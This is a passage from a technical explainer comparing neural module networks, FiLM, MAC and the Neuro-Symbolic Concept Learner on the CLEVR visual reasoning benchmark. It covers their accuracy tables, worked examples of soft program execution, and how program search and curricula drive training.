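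Mascharka and colleagues keep Johnson and colleagues' program generator but go back to attention maps. Modules that find objects with a property, follow a spatial relation or look for matching objects all return a map. The "and" and "or" modules need no training because they take the smaller or larger of two values at each position. The maps also avoid a problem with counting. Many attention methods force the weights over an image to add up to 1, so one car gets a weight of 1 but two cars get 0.5 each. Here, each position can take any value between 0 and 1 independently, so both cars can get a weight of 1.

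The system scored 98.7% on CLEVR, and Mascharka and colleagues made two improvements after inspecting the maps. They added a small penalty for unnecessary attention because some maps had faint attention on the empty background, and they doubled the grid to 28 by 28 because other maps were too coarse to separate objects close together. With both changes, accuracy rose to 99.1%. They trained the modules on the correct programs for all 700,000 training questions, as Johnson and colleagues had done for their 96.9% result.

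They also measured the precision and recall of the property-finding modules' attention maps against the true positions of the objects. Precision is the share of attended regions that are correct, and recall is the share of correct regions that the module attends to.

| Version | Precision | Recall | CLEVR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.41 | 0.86 | 98.7% |
| With penalty | 0.90 | 0.92 | 98.5% |
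| With penalty and finer grid | 0.98 | 0.99 | 99.1% |

In the original version, nearly 99% of the answers were right even though the precision of the attention maps was only 0.41. Mascharka and colleagues explain that later modules could ignore attention on the background, so training on the answers never reduced it. Most of the errors were harmless, since precision was 0.95 when they counted only objects. Still, the result confirms that accuracy is little evidence that an intermediate map is correct. They needed an explicit penalty to clean up the maps, and the penalty on its own slightly lowered accuracy.

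Even the final version can only be partly inspected, because the modules that count objects, check whether they exist or identify a property return blocks of features rather than maps. A person can see which objects the system selected but not how it counted them.

### Making the choice of module gradual

All of these systems choose one module or another, and the successful ones on CLEVR needed annotated programs to learn that choice. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, removed the discrete choice from training. At each step, their system runs every module and averages the results. If module m has weight w_m and would produce the memory A_m, the new memory is

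A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + w_M A_M,

where the weights add up to 1. If a step gives "find" a weight of 0.6 and "transform" 0.4, a slight shift towards "find" changes the result slightly. Gradient descent can therefore adjust the weights directly, without REINFORCE. The price is that the system has to run all nine modules at every step.

The memory is a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first one removed. The layout compare(find(), transform(find())) compares one object with another that is related to a third. The first find module puts its map on the stack, and the second puts another on top. Transform removes the top map, shifts the map's attention and puts the result back. Compare then removes both maps and produces an answer. The stack lets the system handle branching layouts while working through one step at a time.

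Trained without annotated programs, the Stack Neural Module Network scored 93.0% on CLEVR, 24 points more than the End-to-End Module Network trained from scratch. With expert layouts, it scored 96.5%. On the photographs in the second version of the VQA dataset, expert layouts made little difference, and the model scored 64.0% with them and 64.1% without. The expert layouts for this dataset came from a parser, so they may not have been very good.

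Training mostly removed the blending of modules, which makes the computation easier to read as a sequence of steps. Even without expert layouts, the average step put over 98% of its weight on one of the nine modules. When Hu and colleagues forced the system to use only the top module at each step, accuracy fell to 90.0% for the version trained without expert layouts and to 94.8% for the version trained with them. The small remaining weights therefore affected some answers, so a list of the top modules describes the computation closely but not perfectly.

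### FiLM and MAC

While module networks were improving, two networks without modules reached similar scores on CLEVR with no annotated programs. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, used an ordinary image network with four main blocks and let the question adjust it. FiLM stands for feature-wise linear modulation. If F is one of the network's feature maps, the adjustment is

FiLM(F) = γF + β,

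where another network computes the numbers γ and β from the question. Setting both to zero turns a feature map off, and a large γ strengthens it. Each of the four blocks has 128 feature maps, so a question affects the image processing through 4 × 128 × 2 = 1,024 numbers. The sequence of operations is the same for every question.

MAC (memory, attention and composition) has more structure. *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (Hudson and Manning, 2018) describes it as a chain of identical cells. Each cell attends to some words of the question, uses them to attend to part of the image, and adds what it finds to a memory. In one example, the network finds a tiny blue block, then the sphere in front of it, and from there a purple cylinder. This resembles how a module network works, but MAC uses the same kind of cell for every step and has no list of operations.

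Each CLEVR score in the table comes from the system's own paper, except the score for the original modules, which comes from Hu and colleagues' retraining.

| System | Annotated programs | CLEVR accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 92.6% |
| Original modules, expert layouts | about 700,000 | 72.1% |
| End-to-End Module Network | none | 69.0% |
| End-to-End Module Network | about 700,000 | 83.7% |
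| Inferring and Executing Programs | 9,000 | 88.6% |
| Inferring and Executing Programs | 18,000 | 95.4% |
| Inferring and Executing Programs | 700,000 | 96.9% |
| Transparency by Design | 700,000 | 99.1% |
| Stack Neural Module Network | none | 93.0% |
| Stack Neural Module Network | about 700,000 | 96.5% |
| FiLM | none | 97.7% |
| MAC | none | 98.9% |

The human score comes from crowd workers who answered 5,500 of the questions. It reflects lapses of attention as well as the difficulty of the questions, so a system can beat it on CLEVR without seeing or reasoning better than people in general. These results are from 2017 and 2018 and are now useful for comparing the designs.

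Two figures in a widely copied comparison differ between papers. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) lists the End-to-End Module Network at 88.8%, as Mascharka and colleagues had done earlier. This is probably a copying error, because 88.8% is also the figure in the same row for questions that compare attributes, and the network's scores on most other types of question are lower. Mao and colleagues also list FiLM at 97.6%, which Perez and colleagues report for a version trained from raw pixels. They report 97.7% for a version that starts from pretrained image features.

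Johnson and colleagues had argued in May 2017 that complex visual reasoning might require building composition explicitly into a model. By September, FiLM, which used neither programs nor modules, had outscored their system. After MAC, the best accuracy result in favor of modules was Transparency by Design's 0.2-point lead over it, which depended on 700,000 annotated programs. Among systems trained without annotated programs, the Stack Neural Module Network made more than six times as many errors as MAC. Modules did not clearly reduce the need for data either. When Mao and colleagues used only a tenth of the training data, Transparency by Design scored 54.2% and MAC 67.3%.

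MAC's success counts less against structure in general, since Hudson and Manning credit it to strong constraints that push the network to work in steps. They object mainly to specialised modules and the supervision these need. FiLM is a stronger challenge to modules because it reaches high accuracy on CLEVR without attention maps or steps that vary with the question. Defenders of modules then had to argue from other benefits, such as handling new combinations or helping people understand the system.

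### Do people understand modular systems better?

Hu and colleagues tested the claim about understanding by comparing the Stack Neural Module Network with MAC. Crowd workers saw what each system attended to at every step, in both the question and the image. In one task, they rated how clearly they could follow the steps in 200 examples per system, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). In the other, they predicted whether the system's answer was right without seeing the answer. For each system, 100 answers were right and 100 were wrong, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

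| System | Clarity | Correct predictions (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack network, expert layouts | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 |
| Stack network, no expert layouts | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 |

The raters clearly preferred the modular system's steps. But its display also named the module used at each step, while MAC has no modules to name. MAC also always took 12 steps, more than the modular system needed on average. Shorter, labeled explanations may be easier to follow whether or not they are accurate.

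The prediction task is a better test of understanding, and its results are much weaker. Only the version trained without expert layouts did reliably better than guessing, and the three intervals overlap, so the study does not show that people could predict the modular system's failures better than MAC's. The version trained with expert layouts had the highest clarity score but the lowest prediction score. Hu and colleagues suspect that it had learned to imitate the expert layouts without using them to solve the problem. If they are right, its layouts were plausible but not faithful, though the difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

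## How the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner represents a scene and runs a program

Two later systems replaced the trained modules of a module network with fixed operations. *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) used neural networks only to process the image and the question, and did the reasoning in ordinary Python code. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner (Mao and colleagues, 2019) also uses fixed operations, but runs them on learned vectors instead of labels.

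### Exact programs on labelled scenes

The system of Yi and colleagues starts with a scene parser, which turns the image into a table with one row per object, listing its shape, size, colour, material and coordinates. Mask R-CNN, a standard network that finds and outlines objects, gives each object one of 48 labels, such as "blue rubber cube", that combine three shapes, two materials and eight colours. A second network estimates each object's position from the outlined region and the whole image.

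A question parser built from LSTMs then writes the program as a list of function names, and an executor runs the matching Python functions in order. Take the question "What colour is the cube left of the sphere?" and a scene with a red cube on the left, a green sphere in the middle and a blue cube on the right. The program is

scene, filter_shape[sphere], unique, relate_left, filter_shape[cube], unique, query_color.

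The first function returns all three objects, and the second keeps the sphere. The function unique takes the only object out of a list, here the sphere, and relate_left returns everything to the left of it, which is just the red cube. The cube filter keeps the cube, unique takes it out of its list, and query_color looks up its color, red, in the table. None of these functions has any weights to train.

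The system scored 99.8% on CLEVR with 270 annotated programs, three for each of the 90 question templates. Accuracy fell to 89.5% with 180 programs and 74.4% with 90. The question parser first learned from the annotated programs, then continued training with REINFORCE on questions and answers alone.

Yi and colleagues also checked whether the programs were correct. Their parser, trained with 500 annotated programs, produced the correct program 88% of the time. With 9,000 annotations, the system of Johnson and colleagues, which has trained modules, recovered only about half of the programs, and it tended to produce long, wrong programs that still led to the right answer. A fixed executor probably helps because, unlike trained modules, it cannot adapt to a wrong program.

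The system had more help than the 270 programs. Yi and colleagues trained its scene parser on 4,000 images in which every object had an outline and a full list of attributes. A computer can generate these labels automatically for rendered scenes, but people would have to write them for photographs. On questions written by people, its advantage over Johnson and colleagues' system shrank as the number of annotated programs grew. It scored 67.8% against 49.2% with 500 programs, and 67.0% against 66.6% with 18,000.

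Exact reasoning can still give wrong answers when the scene parser mislabels objects, as Yi and colleagues found on CoGenT, which tests new pairings of colour and shape. In the training condition, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. The test condition swaps the two sets of colours, and spheres can have any colour in both. The system scored 99.8% in the first condition and 63.9% in the second, the lowest of the five systems compared. The programs and the executor worked correctly, but the scene parser had learned to recognise shapes partly by their colour. When Yi and colleagues fine-tuned the parser only on images from the second condition, the system scored 98.9% on the second and 64.9% on the first. Adding a separate shape network that received only grey images raised the score on the second condition to 98.4%, without any training images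 from that condition.

### Keeping vectors instead of labels

With a labelled table, the vision component also cannot learn from the answers. Choosing a label is a discrete decision, like choosing a layout, so gradient descent cannot adjust it. This is why Yi and colleagues needed labelled scenes.

The concept learner avoids the problem by postponing the labels. Each object remains a vector until a program tests, for example, whether it is red. The test gives a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, so a slight change in the vector slightly changes the score and therefore the answer. This allowed Mao and colleagues to train the system on images, questions and answers, without attribute labels or annotated programs.

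The system still needs some labelled data to locate the objects. It uses a Mask R-CNN that Mao and colleagues had trained on 4,000 CLEVR images with boxes drawn around the objects. The network proposes a box for each object, and ResNet-34, a standard image-recognition network, computes one set of features for the box and another for the whole image. Joining the two sets end to end gives the object's vector. The whole image matters for relative attributes such as size, since a small cube near the camera can fill as much of the picture as a large one far away.

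### Attribute operators and concept embeddings

An object's vector combines everything the network has extracted about it. A red cube and a red sphere should count as similar when the question is about colour and different when it is about shape, but a single measure of similarity between their vectors cannot do both. The concept learner therefore has an attribute operator for each attribute, a learned mapping from object vectors into a separate space for colour, shape, material or size. Each concept is represented by a learned vector called a concept embedding. The embeddings for cube, sphere and cylinder are in the shape space, and the system classifies an object's shape by finding the embedding closest to the object's vector in that space.

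If oᵢ is the vector of object i, u the shape operator and v the embedding of "cube", the formula is

Pr(object i is a cube) = σ((⟨u(oᵢ), v⟩ − γ) / τ).

The angle brackets stand for cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant γ is the similarity at which the result is exactly 0.5, and τ sets how quickly it moves away from 0.5 on either side. With invented values of γ = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, a similarity of 0.8 gives σ(3) ≈ 0.95 and a similarity of 0.2 gives σ(−3) ≈ 0.05. (The main text of the paper prints the division by τ outside the sigmoid, which could produce probabilities above 1. The appendix has it inside.)

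The full formula also covers which attribute a concept belongs to. Each concept has a second list of numbers, b, with one weight per attribute, and the weights sum to 1. The system computes the expression inside the sigmoid for every attribute and takes the average weighted by b. For "red", nearly all the weight should be on colour.

The system scores relations in much the same way. For "left", it joins the vectors of two objects and compares the result with the embedding of "left". To check whether two objects have the same colour, it compares their vectors directly in the colour space without using any colour concept, so in principle it can match objects whose colour it has no word for.

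Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2025) later stated this as a general definition in *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*. A concept consists of parameters, a program, and neural networks or vectors. For "orange", the parameter is an object x, the program is filter(x, ORANGE), and the vector is ORANGE. The program determines how the concept can combine with others, and the vector connects it to what orange things look like.

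### Thirteen operations

The concept learner builds its programs from a domain-specific language (DSL), a fixed list of operations that Mao and colleagues wrote by hand. The DSL for CLEVR has 13 operations, each of which accepts and returns only certain types of data. The types are a single object, a set of objects, a whole number, a yes-or-no value, an attribute such as colour, an object concept such as red, and a relational concept such as left. Filter, for example, takes an object concept and a set and returns a set. Count takes a set and returns a number, so Count(Filter(Red, Scene())) is a valid program. Filter(Red, Count(Scene())) is invalid because it gives Filter a number instead of a set.

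Yi and colleagues used a separate filter function for each value, such as blue or brown. The concept learner has a single Filter operation that takes the concept as an input, so adding a new colour requires a new vector but no new code.

In module networks, the trained networks are the operations. According to Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2025), the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner differs mainly in that its trained networks only connect concepts to the input, while its operations are fixed functions. They credit this separation with large gains in data efficiency and generalization, but note the drawback that someone has to supply the list of operations. Training on answers cannot add an operation that is missing from the list.

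### From a question to a program

Before parsing, hand-written rules pick out the concept words in the question and mark their types. "What colour is the cube left of the sphere?" becomes roughly "What [attribute 1] is the [object concept 1] [relation 1] of the [object concept 2]?" The rules also merge neighbouring words, so that "red matte object" counts as one concept. Writing such rules is possible because CLEVR's concept words are known in advance. Mao and colleagues left discovering these words automatically to future work. The system therefore learns what red things look like, but the rules supply the information that "red" names a property of objects.

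A GRU, a relative of the LSTM, then turns the question into a vector f₀, and the parser builds the program from the outside in:

1. From f₀, one small network chooses the operation Query. Query needs an attribute, so a second network chooses one of the concepts in the question, here "colour". A third network produces a new vector, f₁, for the part of the program that Query will take as input.
2. From f₁, the parser chooses Filter with "cube" and produces f₂.
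3. From f₂, it chooses Relate with "left" and produces f₃.
4. From f₃, it chooses Filter with "sphere" and produces f₄.
5. From f₄, it chooses Scene, which needs no input, and stops.

The result is

Query(Colour, Filter(Cube, Relate(Left, Filter(Sphere, Scene())))).

The procedure is recursive, since each step applies the same function to a smaller part of the program. For an operation with two inputs, such as the intersection of two sets, the parser produces two new vectors and builds each branch separately.

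For a concept word, the GRU receives only the word's type and position, so "cube" and "sphere" give it the same input when they are in the same position. The parser can therefore handle a new colour word without retraining, as long as the rules mark it as an object concept. It also follows that "red" has two unrelated representations, one for parsing sentences and one for recognising red things.

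### Running a program on uncertain sets

The concept learner represents a set of objects as a list of numbers s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, one for each of the n objects in the scene, where sᵢ is the probability that object i belongs to the set. This list is an attention map over objects instead of image positions. It also represents a single object as a list of n numbers, p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, where pᵢ is the probability that the single object is object i, so these numbers add up to 1.

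Mao and colleagues give a rule for every operation. The table covers ten of the operations, and the other three compare the sizes of two sets.

| Operation | Input | Output | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | none | set | every object gets 1 |
| Filter | set s, concept c | set | min(sᵢ, Pr(i is c)) |
| Relate | object p, relation r | set | Σⱼ pⱼ · Pr(i has relation r to j) |
| AERelate | object p, attribute a | set | Σⱼ pⱼ · Pr(i and j have the same a) |
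| Intersection | sets s and t | set | min(sᵢ, tᵢ) |
| Union | sets s and t | set | max(sᵢ, tᵢ) |
| Exist | set s | yes or no | the largest sᵢ |
| Count | set s | number | Σᵢ sᵢ |
| Query | object p, attribute a | concept | Σᵢ pᵢ · (share of c in object i's scores for a) |
| AEQuery | objects p and q, attribute a | yes or no | Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ · Pr(i and j have the same a) |

If all the numbers are 0 or 1, these rules give the same results as exact code. For values in between, they only approximate the laws of probability. Suppose five objects each have an independent 0.5 chance of being red. The probability that at least one is red is 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97, but Exist returns 0.5. The minimum in Filter can instead give a result that is too high. An object that scores 0.9 for red and 0.9 for cube keeps 0.9, whereas independent chances would give 0.81. The intermediate values are therefore better read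 as scores than as calibrated probabilities.

Count usually returns a fraction. With three red objects at 0.95 and four others at 0.05, it returns 3.05. To compare two such totals, N₁ and N₂, the system uses a sigmoid again:

Pr(N₁ = N₂) = σ((γ_c − |N₁ − N₂|) / (γ_c τ_c)),

with γ_c = 0.5 and τ_c = 0.25. Equal totals give σ(4) ≈ 0.98, and totals that differ by one give σ(−4) ≈ 0.02. The rule for "fewer" is

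Pr(N₁ < N₂) = σ((N₂ − N₁ − 1 + γ_c) / τ_c),

and the rule for "more" swaps the two totals. These are less decisive. If the second set has exactly one more object than the first, the probability that the first is smaller comes out at σ(2) ≈ 0.88. Once training is over, the system can also round all the scores to yes or no and run the program exactly, as Yi and colleagues do.

### From a set to a single object

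Filter returns a set, but Relate and Query need a single object. "Left of the sphere" makes sense only if the question means one particular sphere. Yi and colleagues' executor calls unique at this point, and the concept learner converts the set automatically with

p = softmax(σ⁻¹(s)).

Here σ⁻¹(x) = log(x/(1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds. Softmax raises e to the power of each number in a list and divides each result by their total. Raising e to a power undoes the logarithm, so the formula reduces to

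pᵢ = [sᵢ/(1 − sᵢ)] / Σⱼ [sⱼ/(1 − sⱼ)].

The system calculates the odds for each object and scales them to add up to 1. This gives the leading candidate a larger share than scaling the probabilities would. For example, if the probabilities are 0.05, 0.95 and 0.10, dividing each by their total of 1.10 gives the second object 0.86. The corresponding odds are 0.053, 19 and 0.111, and dividing these by their total gives it 0.991.

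The conversion always produces weights that add up to 1, even when a description fits no object or more than one. If a scene has no sphere and its three objects score 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10, the third still gets a weight of 0.51. If there are two clear spheres, each gets about half the weight, and the next step blends them. The concept learner checks for both cases during execution and can stop and report the problem instead of answering.

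### A worked example

The scene is the same as before, with a red cube on the left (object 1), a green sphere in the middle (object 2) and a blue cube on the right (object 3). All the numbers are invented, and γ = 0.5 and τ = 0.1 as above.

**Filter(Sphere)** takes the minimum of each object's score from Scene, which is always 1, and its score for "sphere". Suppose the three objects' shape vectors have similarities of 0.20, 0.80 and 0.28 to the embedding of "sphere". The concept formula turns these into scores of 0.05, 0.95 and 0.10. The filter outputs these scores unchanged because they are all below 1.

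**Conversion to one object.** As calculated above, scaling the odds gives 0.003, 0.991 and 0.006. The program now refers almost entirely to object 2.

**Relate(Left).** This step needs a score for every pair of objects. Suppose object 1 scores 0.02, 0.96 and 0.98 for being left of objects 1, 2 and 3. (The system computes a score for an object and itself too, which should be close to zero.) Object 2 scores 0.03, 0.02 and 0.95, and object 3 scores 0.02, 0.04 and 0.02. The new value for object 1 is

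0.003 × 0.02 + 0.991 × 0.96 + 0.006 × 0.98 ≈ 0.96.

The same sum gives 0.03 for object 2 and 0.04 for object 3. Without the conversion, the weights would be 0.05, 0.95 and 0.10, and the sum for object 1 would be 1.011, which cannot be a probability.

**Filter(Cube)** takes the smaller of each object's previous score and its cube score. The cube scores are 0.97, 0.02 and 0.92, so the results are 0.96, 0.02 and 0.04. Object 3 is clearly a cube, but its score stays at 0.04 because it is on the wrong side of the sphere.

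**Query(Colour).** Query takes a single object, so the system converts again and gets 0.997, 0.001 and 0.002 for the three objects. For simplicity, suppose there are only three colours. Object 1 scores 0.95 for red, 0.04 for green and 0.06 for blue. These scores add up to 1.05, so red's share is 0.95/1.05 ≈ 0.905. Multiplying by 0.997 gives about 0.90, and the other two objects add almost nothing. The probabilities are about 0.90 for red, 0.04 for green and 0.06 for blue, so the answer is "red".

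| Step | Object 1 (red cube) | Object 2 (green sphere) | Object 3 (blue cube) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter(Sphere) | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Converted to one object | 0.003 | 0.991 | 0.006 |
| Relate(Left) | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Filter(Cube) | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Converted to one object | 0.997 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

### What a person can read

A person can read the program and every number in the table above, and check each row against the picture. They can also ask for scores that the program didn't use, such as the score for object 3 being metal. Mao and colleagues trace one failure this way. For the question "What is the color of the big box left of the blue metal cylinder?", execution stopped at the first filter because no object matched. The cylinder's scores showed that the system had classified its colour and shape correctly but its material as rubber. In another example, the system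 picked out a dish instead of a cake in a photograph but still gave the right answer, so the answer alone would not have revealed the mistake.

The fixed operations also make the concept learner's steps more trustworthy than those of a module network. A trained counting module could compensate for an inaccurate filter, but the concept learner's Count operation only adds up the filter's scores. If the filter in the earlier example gave 0.3 to each of the four objects that aren't red, the total would be 4.05 instead of 3.05. The answer would be wrong, and training would push those scores down.

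But the vectors are as opaque as in any other neural network. If object 3 scores 0.10 for "sphere", a person can see that its shape vector has a similarity of 0.28 to the embedding of "sphere", but not why. The embedding contains no readable description of a sphere, and the attribute operators that produce the shape vectors are trained mappings with no readable steps. Each object's vector also includes features of the whole image, so its score for "sphere" could depend partly on what else is in the picture. The scene parser of Yi and colleagues produced readable labels for shape, but on CoGenT those labels depended on colour. Reading the concept learner's scores can't rule out a similar problem, because they show how strongly the system applies a concept to an object but not which features of the image it is responding to.

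## How the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner learns and generalizes

The concept learner's thirteen operations are fixed, so training changes only the parser and perception, meaning the image features, attribute operators and concept embeddings that produce the scores. Mao and colleagues trained both parts on images, questions and answers. They describe the system as learning concepts, words and parsing "without explicit supervision on any of them". This is true in the sense that nobody labelled an object as red or wrote a program for the system to copy. But the system had a good deal of other help, and some of its best results depend on that help.

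### How one answer trains two components

Let S be the scene, Q the question and A the correct answer. The parser, with weights Θₛ, gives each possible program P a probability, and perception has weights Θᵥ. Training looks for the weights that maximise

Σ Pr(P | Q; Θₛ) · Pr(A | S, P; Θᵥ),

where the sum runs over all programs. This is the average probability of a right answer, given the programs that the parser might write.

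Perception can learn by ordinary gradient descent because the executor's rules are smooth enough for gradients to pass from the answer back to the vectors. Suppose a picture shows one object, the question is "What colour is the object?" and the correct answer is "red". The object's colour vector starts with a similarity of 0.5 to the embeddings of red, green and blue. With the constants from the earlier example, each colour scores 0.5, so red's share is one third. If the similarity to "red" rises to 0.6, red's score rises to 0.73 and its share to 0.42. Gradient descent therefore moves the object's colour vector and the embedding of "red" closer together.

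Mao and colleagues motivate this with pairs of pictures. If a red cube and a green cube come with the same questions, the answers differ for colour but not for shape. The colour operator therefore has to respond to the difference between the pictures, but responding to it would not improve the shape operator's answers.

In a scene with several objects, the program also determines which object the system learns from. The Query operation multiplies each object's contribution by the weight that object received in the previous step. An object with a weight of 0.997 accounts for nearly all the adjustment, and one with 0.002 for almost none. This works well once the filters can pick out the right objects, but an untrained filter spreads its weight over the whole scene. With ten objects, most of the adjustment to "red" may then come from objects that aren't red.

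The parser's choice of program is discrete, so the parser learns at first by REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

### Searching for programs

Later in training, Mao and colleagues switch from the random draws to an exhaustive search. They freeze perception and round its scores to yes or no. For each question, they then list every valid program, run each one on the scene and keep those that give the right answer. These programs replace the human annotations that other systems use. The search only helps if perception is already fairly accurate, because a correct program can give a wrong answer when the scores are wrong.

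However, a program can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Take the question "How many cubes are left of the sphere?" and the earlier scene, with a red cube on the left, a green sphere in the middle and a blue cube on the right. The correct program is

Count(Filter(Cube, Relate(Left, Filter(Sphere, Scene())))),

which returns 1. But Count(Filter(Sphere, Scene())) also returns 1, because the scene has one sphere. It is wrong as a translation of the question, and nothing in this scene reveals the error. In a scene with two cubes left of the sphere, the correct program returns 2 and the wrong one still returns 1.

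The search also finds programs that differ in form but always give the same answer, so keeping them all does no harm. For example, one program can compare the colours of a cube and a sphere directly, while another checks whether there is a sphere of the same colour as the cube.

### Suppressing the wrong programs

The simplest way to use the search results would be to raise the log-probability of every program that worked. Mao and colleagues instead weight each program by its current probability. Their loss is

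ℓ = Σ wₚ · (−log Pr(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs that gave the right answer, and wₚ is the current value of Pr(p), which training treats as a constant. The slope of log Pr(p) times Pr(p) is the slope of Pr(p) itself. Lowering this loss therefore raises the total probability of the working programs. This is the same push that REINFORCE gives on average, without the noise of random draws.

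A small example shows why the weights matter. Suppose the parser gives the correct program a probability of 0.3 and the wrong one 0.2, and programs that never work share the remaining 0.5. For simplicity, the parser in this example has one score for each complete program, although the real parser builds programs step by step. The table shows the push on each program's score.

| Loss | Scene | Correct program | Wrong program |
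|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | both work | +0.40 | +0.60 |
| Unweighted | only the correct one works | +0.70 | −0.20 |
| Weighted | both work | +0.15 | +0.10 |
| Weighted | only the correct one works | +0.21 | −0.06 |

When both programs work, the unweighted loss pushes the wrong one's probability up harder because it is less likely. If both work in half of all scenes, training with this loss settles with the wrong program at a probability of one third. With the weighted loss, the wrong program's probability also rises at first, by 0.02 on average. But in scenes where both work, the push is proportional to the total probability of the programs other than these two, so it vanishes as they lose probability. Only the scenes where the wrong program fails then affect the balance, and they drive the wrong program's probability towards zero.

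This method needs at least one training scene in which the wrong program fails. If every picture had exactly one cube left of the sphere, training could not distinguish the two programs from the answers. Training also raises a correct program's probability very slowly if that probability starts out tiny. CLEVR seems varied enough to avoid both problems. Mao and colleagues ran the trained parser's programs on the true records of the validation scenes, which removes perception errors, and more than 99.9% gave the right answer.

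### The curriculum

To learn, the perception module needs reasonable programs from the parser, which in turn needs reasonable perception. Mao and colleagues address this with a curriculum, training on easy examples before hard ones. They sort questions by program depth, the number of nested operations, and raise the number of objects per scene from three to ten.

1. The first lesson uses programs of depth 3, such as Query(Shape, Filter(Red, Scene())). The system learns concepts such as colours and shapes.
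2. The second adds relations such as "left of", with programs of depth less than 5. The concepts from the first lesson stay frozen.
3. The third uses all CLEVR questions, with programs up to depth 9. Perception stays frozen at first while the parser learns, and then both train together.

The second lesson required a new type of question. In the original CLEVR programs, a Filter always follows Relate, as in "the cube left of the sphere", which made relations hard to learn. Mao and colleagues added questions such as "What's the number of objects that are left of the cube?", whose answers depend more directly on the relation.

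Without the gradual increase in the number of objects, perception stayed near chance, even on questions from the first lesson. A likely reason is that untrained filters in a crowded scene direct most of the learning to the wrong objects. Joint training did not converge without the gradual increase in program depth.

In *A Competence-aware Curriculum for Visual Concepts Learning via Question Answering*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2020) compared random order, the fixed lessons and an adaptive curriculum on their own version of the concept learner. The adaptive method uses the system's past answers to estimate how difficult each concept is and how well the system has learned it. It converts the difference between the two into a probability of recognising the concept, then multiplies the probabilities for all the concepts in a question to estimate the system's chance of answering it. Training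 uses only questions with an estimated chance between about 0.7% and 47%. A question with three concepts at 70% each has a 34% chance and is kept, while one with two concepts at 90% each has an 81% chance and is excluded as too easy.

| Training samples processed | Random order | Fixed lessons | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 43.3% | 44.1% | 53.9% |
| 280,000 | 43.3% | 44.0% | 97.1% |
| 420,000 | 43.4% | 57.2% | 98.5% |
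| 700,000 | 44.7% | 95.9% | 99.3% |

The version with random order eventually converged after about 1.2 million samples, whereas the earlier finding was that training fails without a curriculum. Li and colleagues had first trained their parser on 1,000 questions with correct programs, so the system did not have to learn parsing and perception from scratch at the same time. Together, the two results suggest that the curriculum greatly reduces the training needed when the parser has already been partly trained, and may be indispensable when it hasn't.

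Sorting by depth also qualifies the claim of learning without supervision. Depth is a property of the correct program, so someone has to know the structure of a question before assigning it to a lesson. CLEVR's generator provides this information, but ordinary questions don't come with it. In *Grammar-Based Grounded Lexicon Learning* (2022), Mao, Shi and colleagues later sorted questions for a related system by the number of words, which can be counted without knowing the program.

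### What the results relied on

Every CLEVR result relied on the box-trained object detector, the hand-written operations and the rules for finding concept words. The image network was also pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When Mao and colleagues left out this pretraining, accuracy on CLEVR fell from 98.9% to 98.2%, and only shape recognition became noticeably worse. They report no similar test without the trained detector or the known concept words.

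The table lists the main tests and any further help.

| Test | Concept learner | Best comparison | Further help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying object properties | about 99% | none | none |
| CLEVR with 10% of the images | 98.9% | 68.4% (MAC with object outlines) | none |
| New colour and shape pairings (CoGenT) | 98.9% | none | attribute operators pretrained and frozen |
| Purple, from 100 images | 93.9% | 89.3% (Inferring and Executing Programs) | parser pretrained on all of CLEVR |
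| Larger scenes and longer questions | 98.8% | 91.9% (Transparency by Design) | parser pretrained on all of CLEVR |
| Questions about photographs (VQS) | 44.3% | 46.2% (MAC) | ready-made parser, detector and word vectors |

The accuracy on object properties is good evidence that a model can learn visual concepts from answers to questions once the objects have been located. Accuracy on spatial relations was lower, which Mao and colleagues attribute to the lack of direct questions about them in CLEVR.

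Mao and colleagues couldn't read individual concepts out of the other systems, so they compared all the systems on questions such as "How many red objects are there?" The concept learner scored 98.7%, against 90.6% for the generic modules of Johnson and colleagues, and led the attention-based systems by more than two points. This test favours the concept learner somewhat, since its Count operation is a hand-written sum and the others had to learn to count.

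### Learning from less data

The concept learner's result with fewer training images is more impressive. Mao and colleagues trained it on 5,000 images, about 7% of CLEVR's training set, and it scored 98.9%. With 10% of the images, Transparency by Design scored 54.2% and MAC scored 67.3%. The detector's 4,000 images bring the concept learner's total to 9,000, equivalent to about 13% of the full training set, so these extra images alone don't explain the gap.

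To check whether knowing where the objects are was a large advantage, Mao and colleagues gave the other two systems object outlines and blocked attention outside them. MAC rose to only 68.4% and Transparency by Design to 55.0%. Replacing their image grids with lists of object features made both systems worse, even with all the data, but this variant suited neither design. For example, how one version of Transparency by Design processed the objects depended on their order in the list, which should not affect the answer.

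The concept learner probably needs less data than MAC because it has less to learn. Its operations already contain the procedures for counting, comparing and combining sets, which MAC has to learn from examples. This advantage therefore depends on someone being able to write the necessary operations.

The size of the advantage also depends on the test. In 2022, Mao and colleagues repeated the comparison on a simpler part of CLEVR that has no references such as "it" and no words with several meanings. With 10% of the data, the concept learner scored 98.5% and MAC 85.4%, so the gap shrank from about 31 points to 13. Transparency by Design scored 44.5%. The two papers share three researchers, including the first author, so the 2022 comparison isn't an independent replication.

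### New pairings and a new colour

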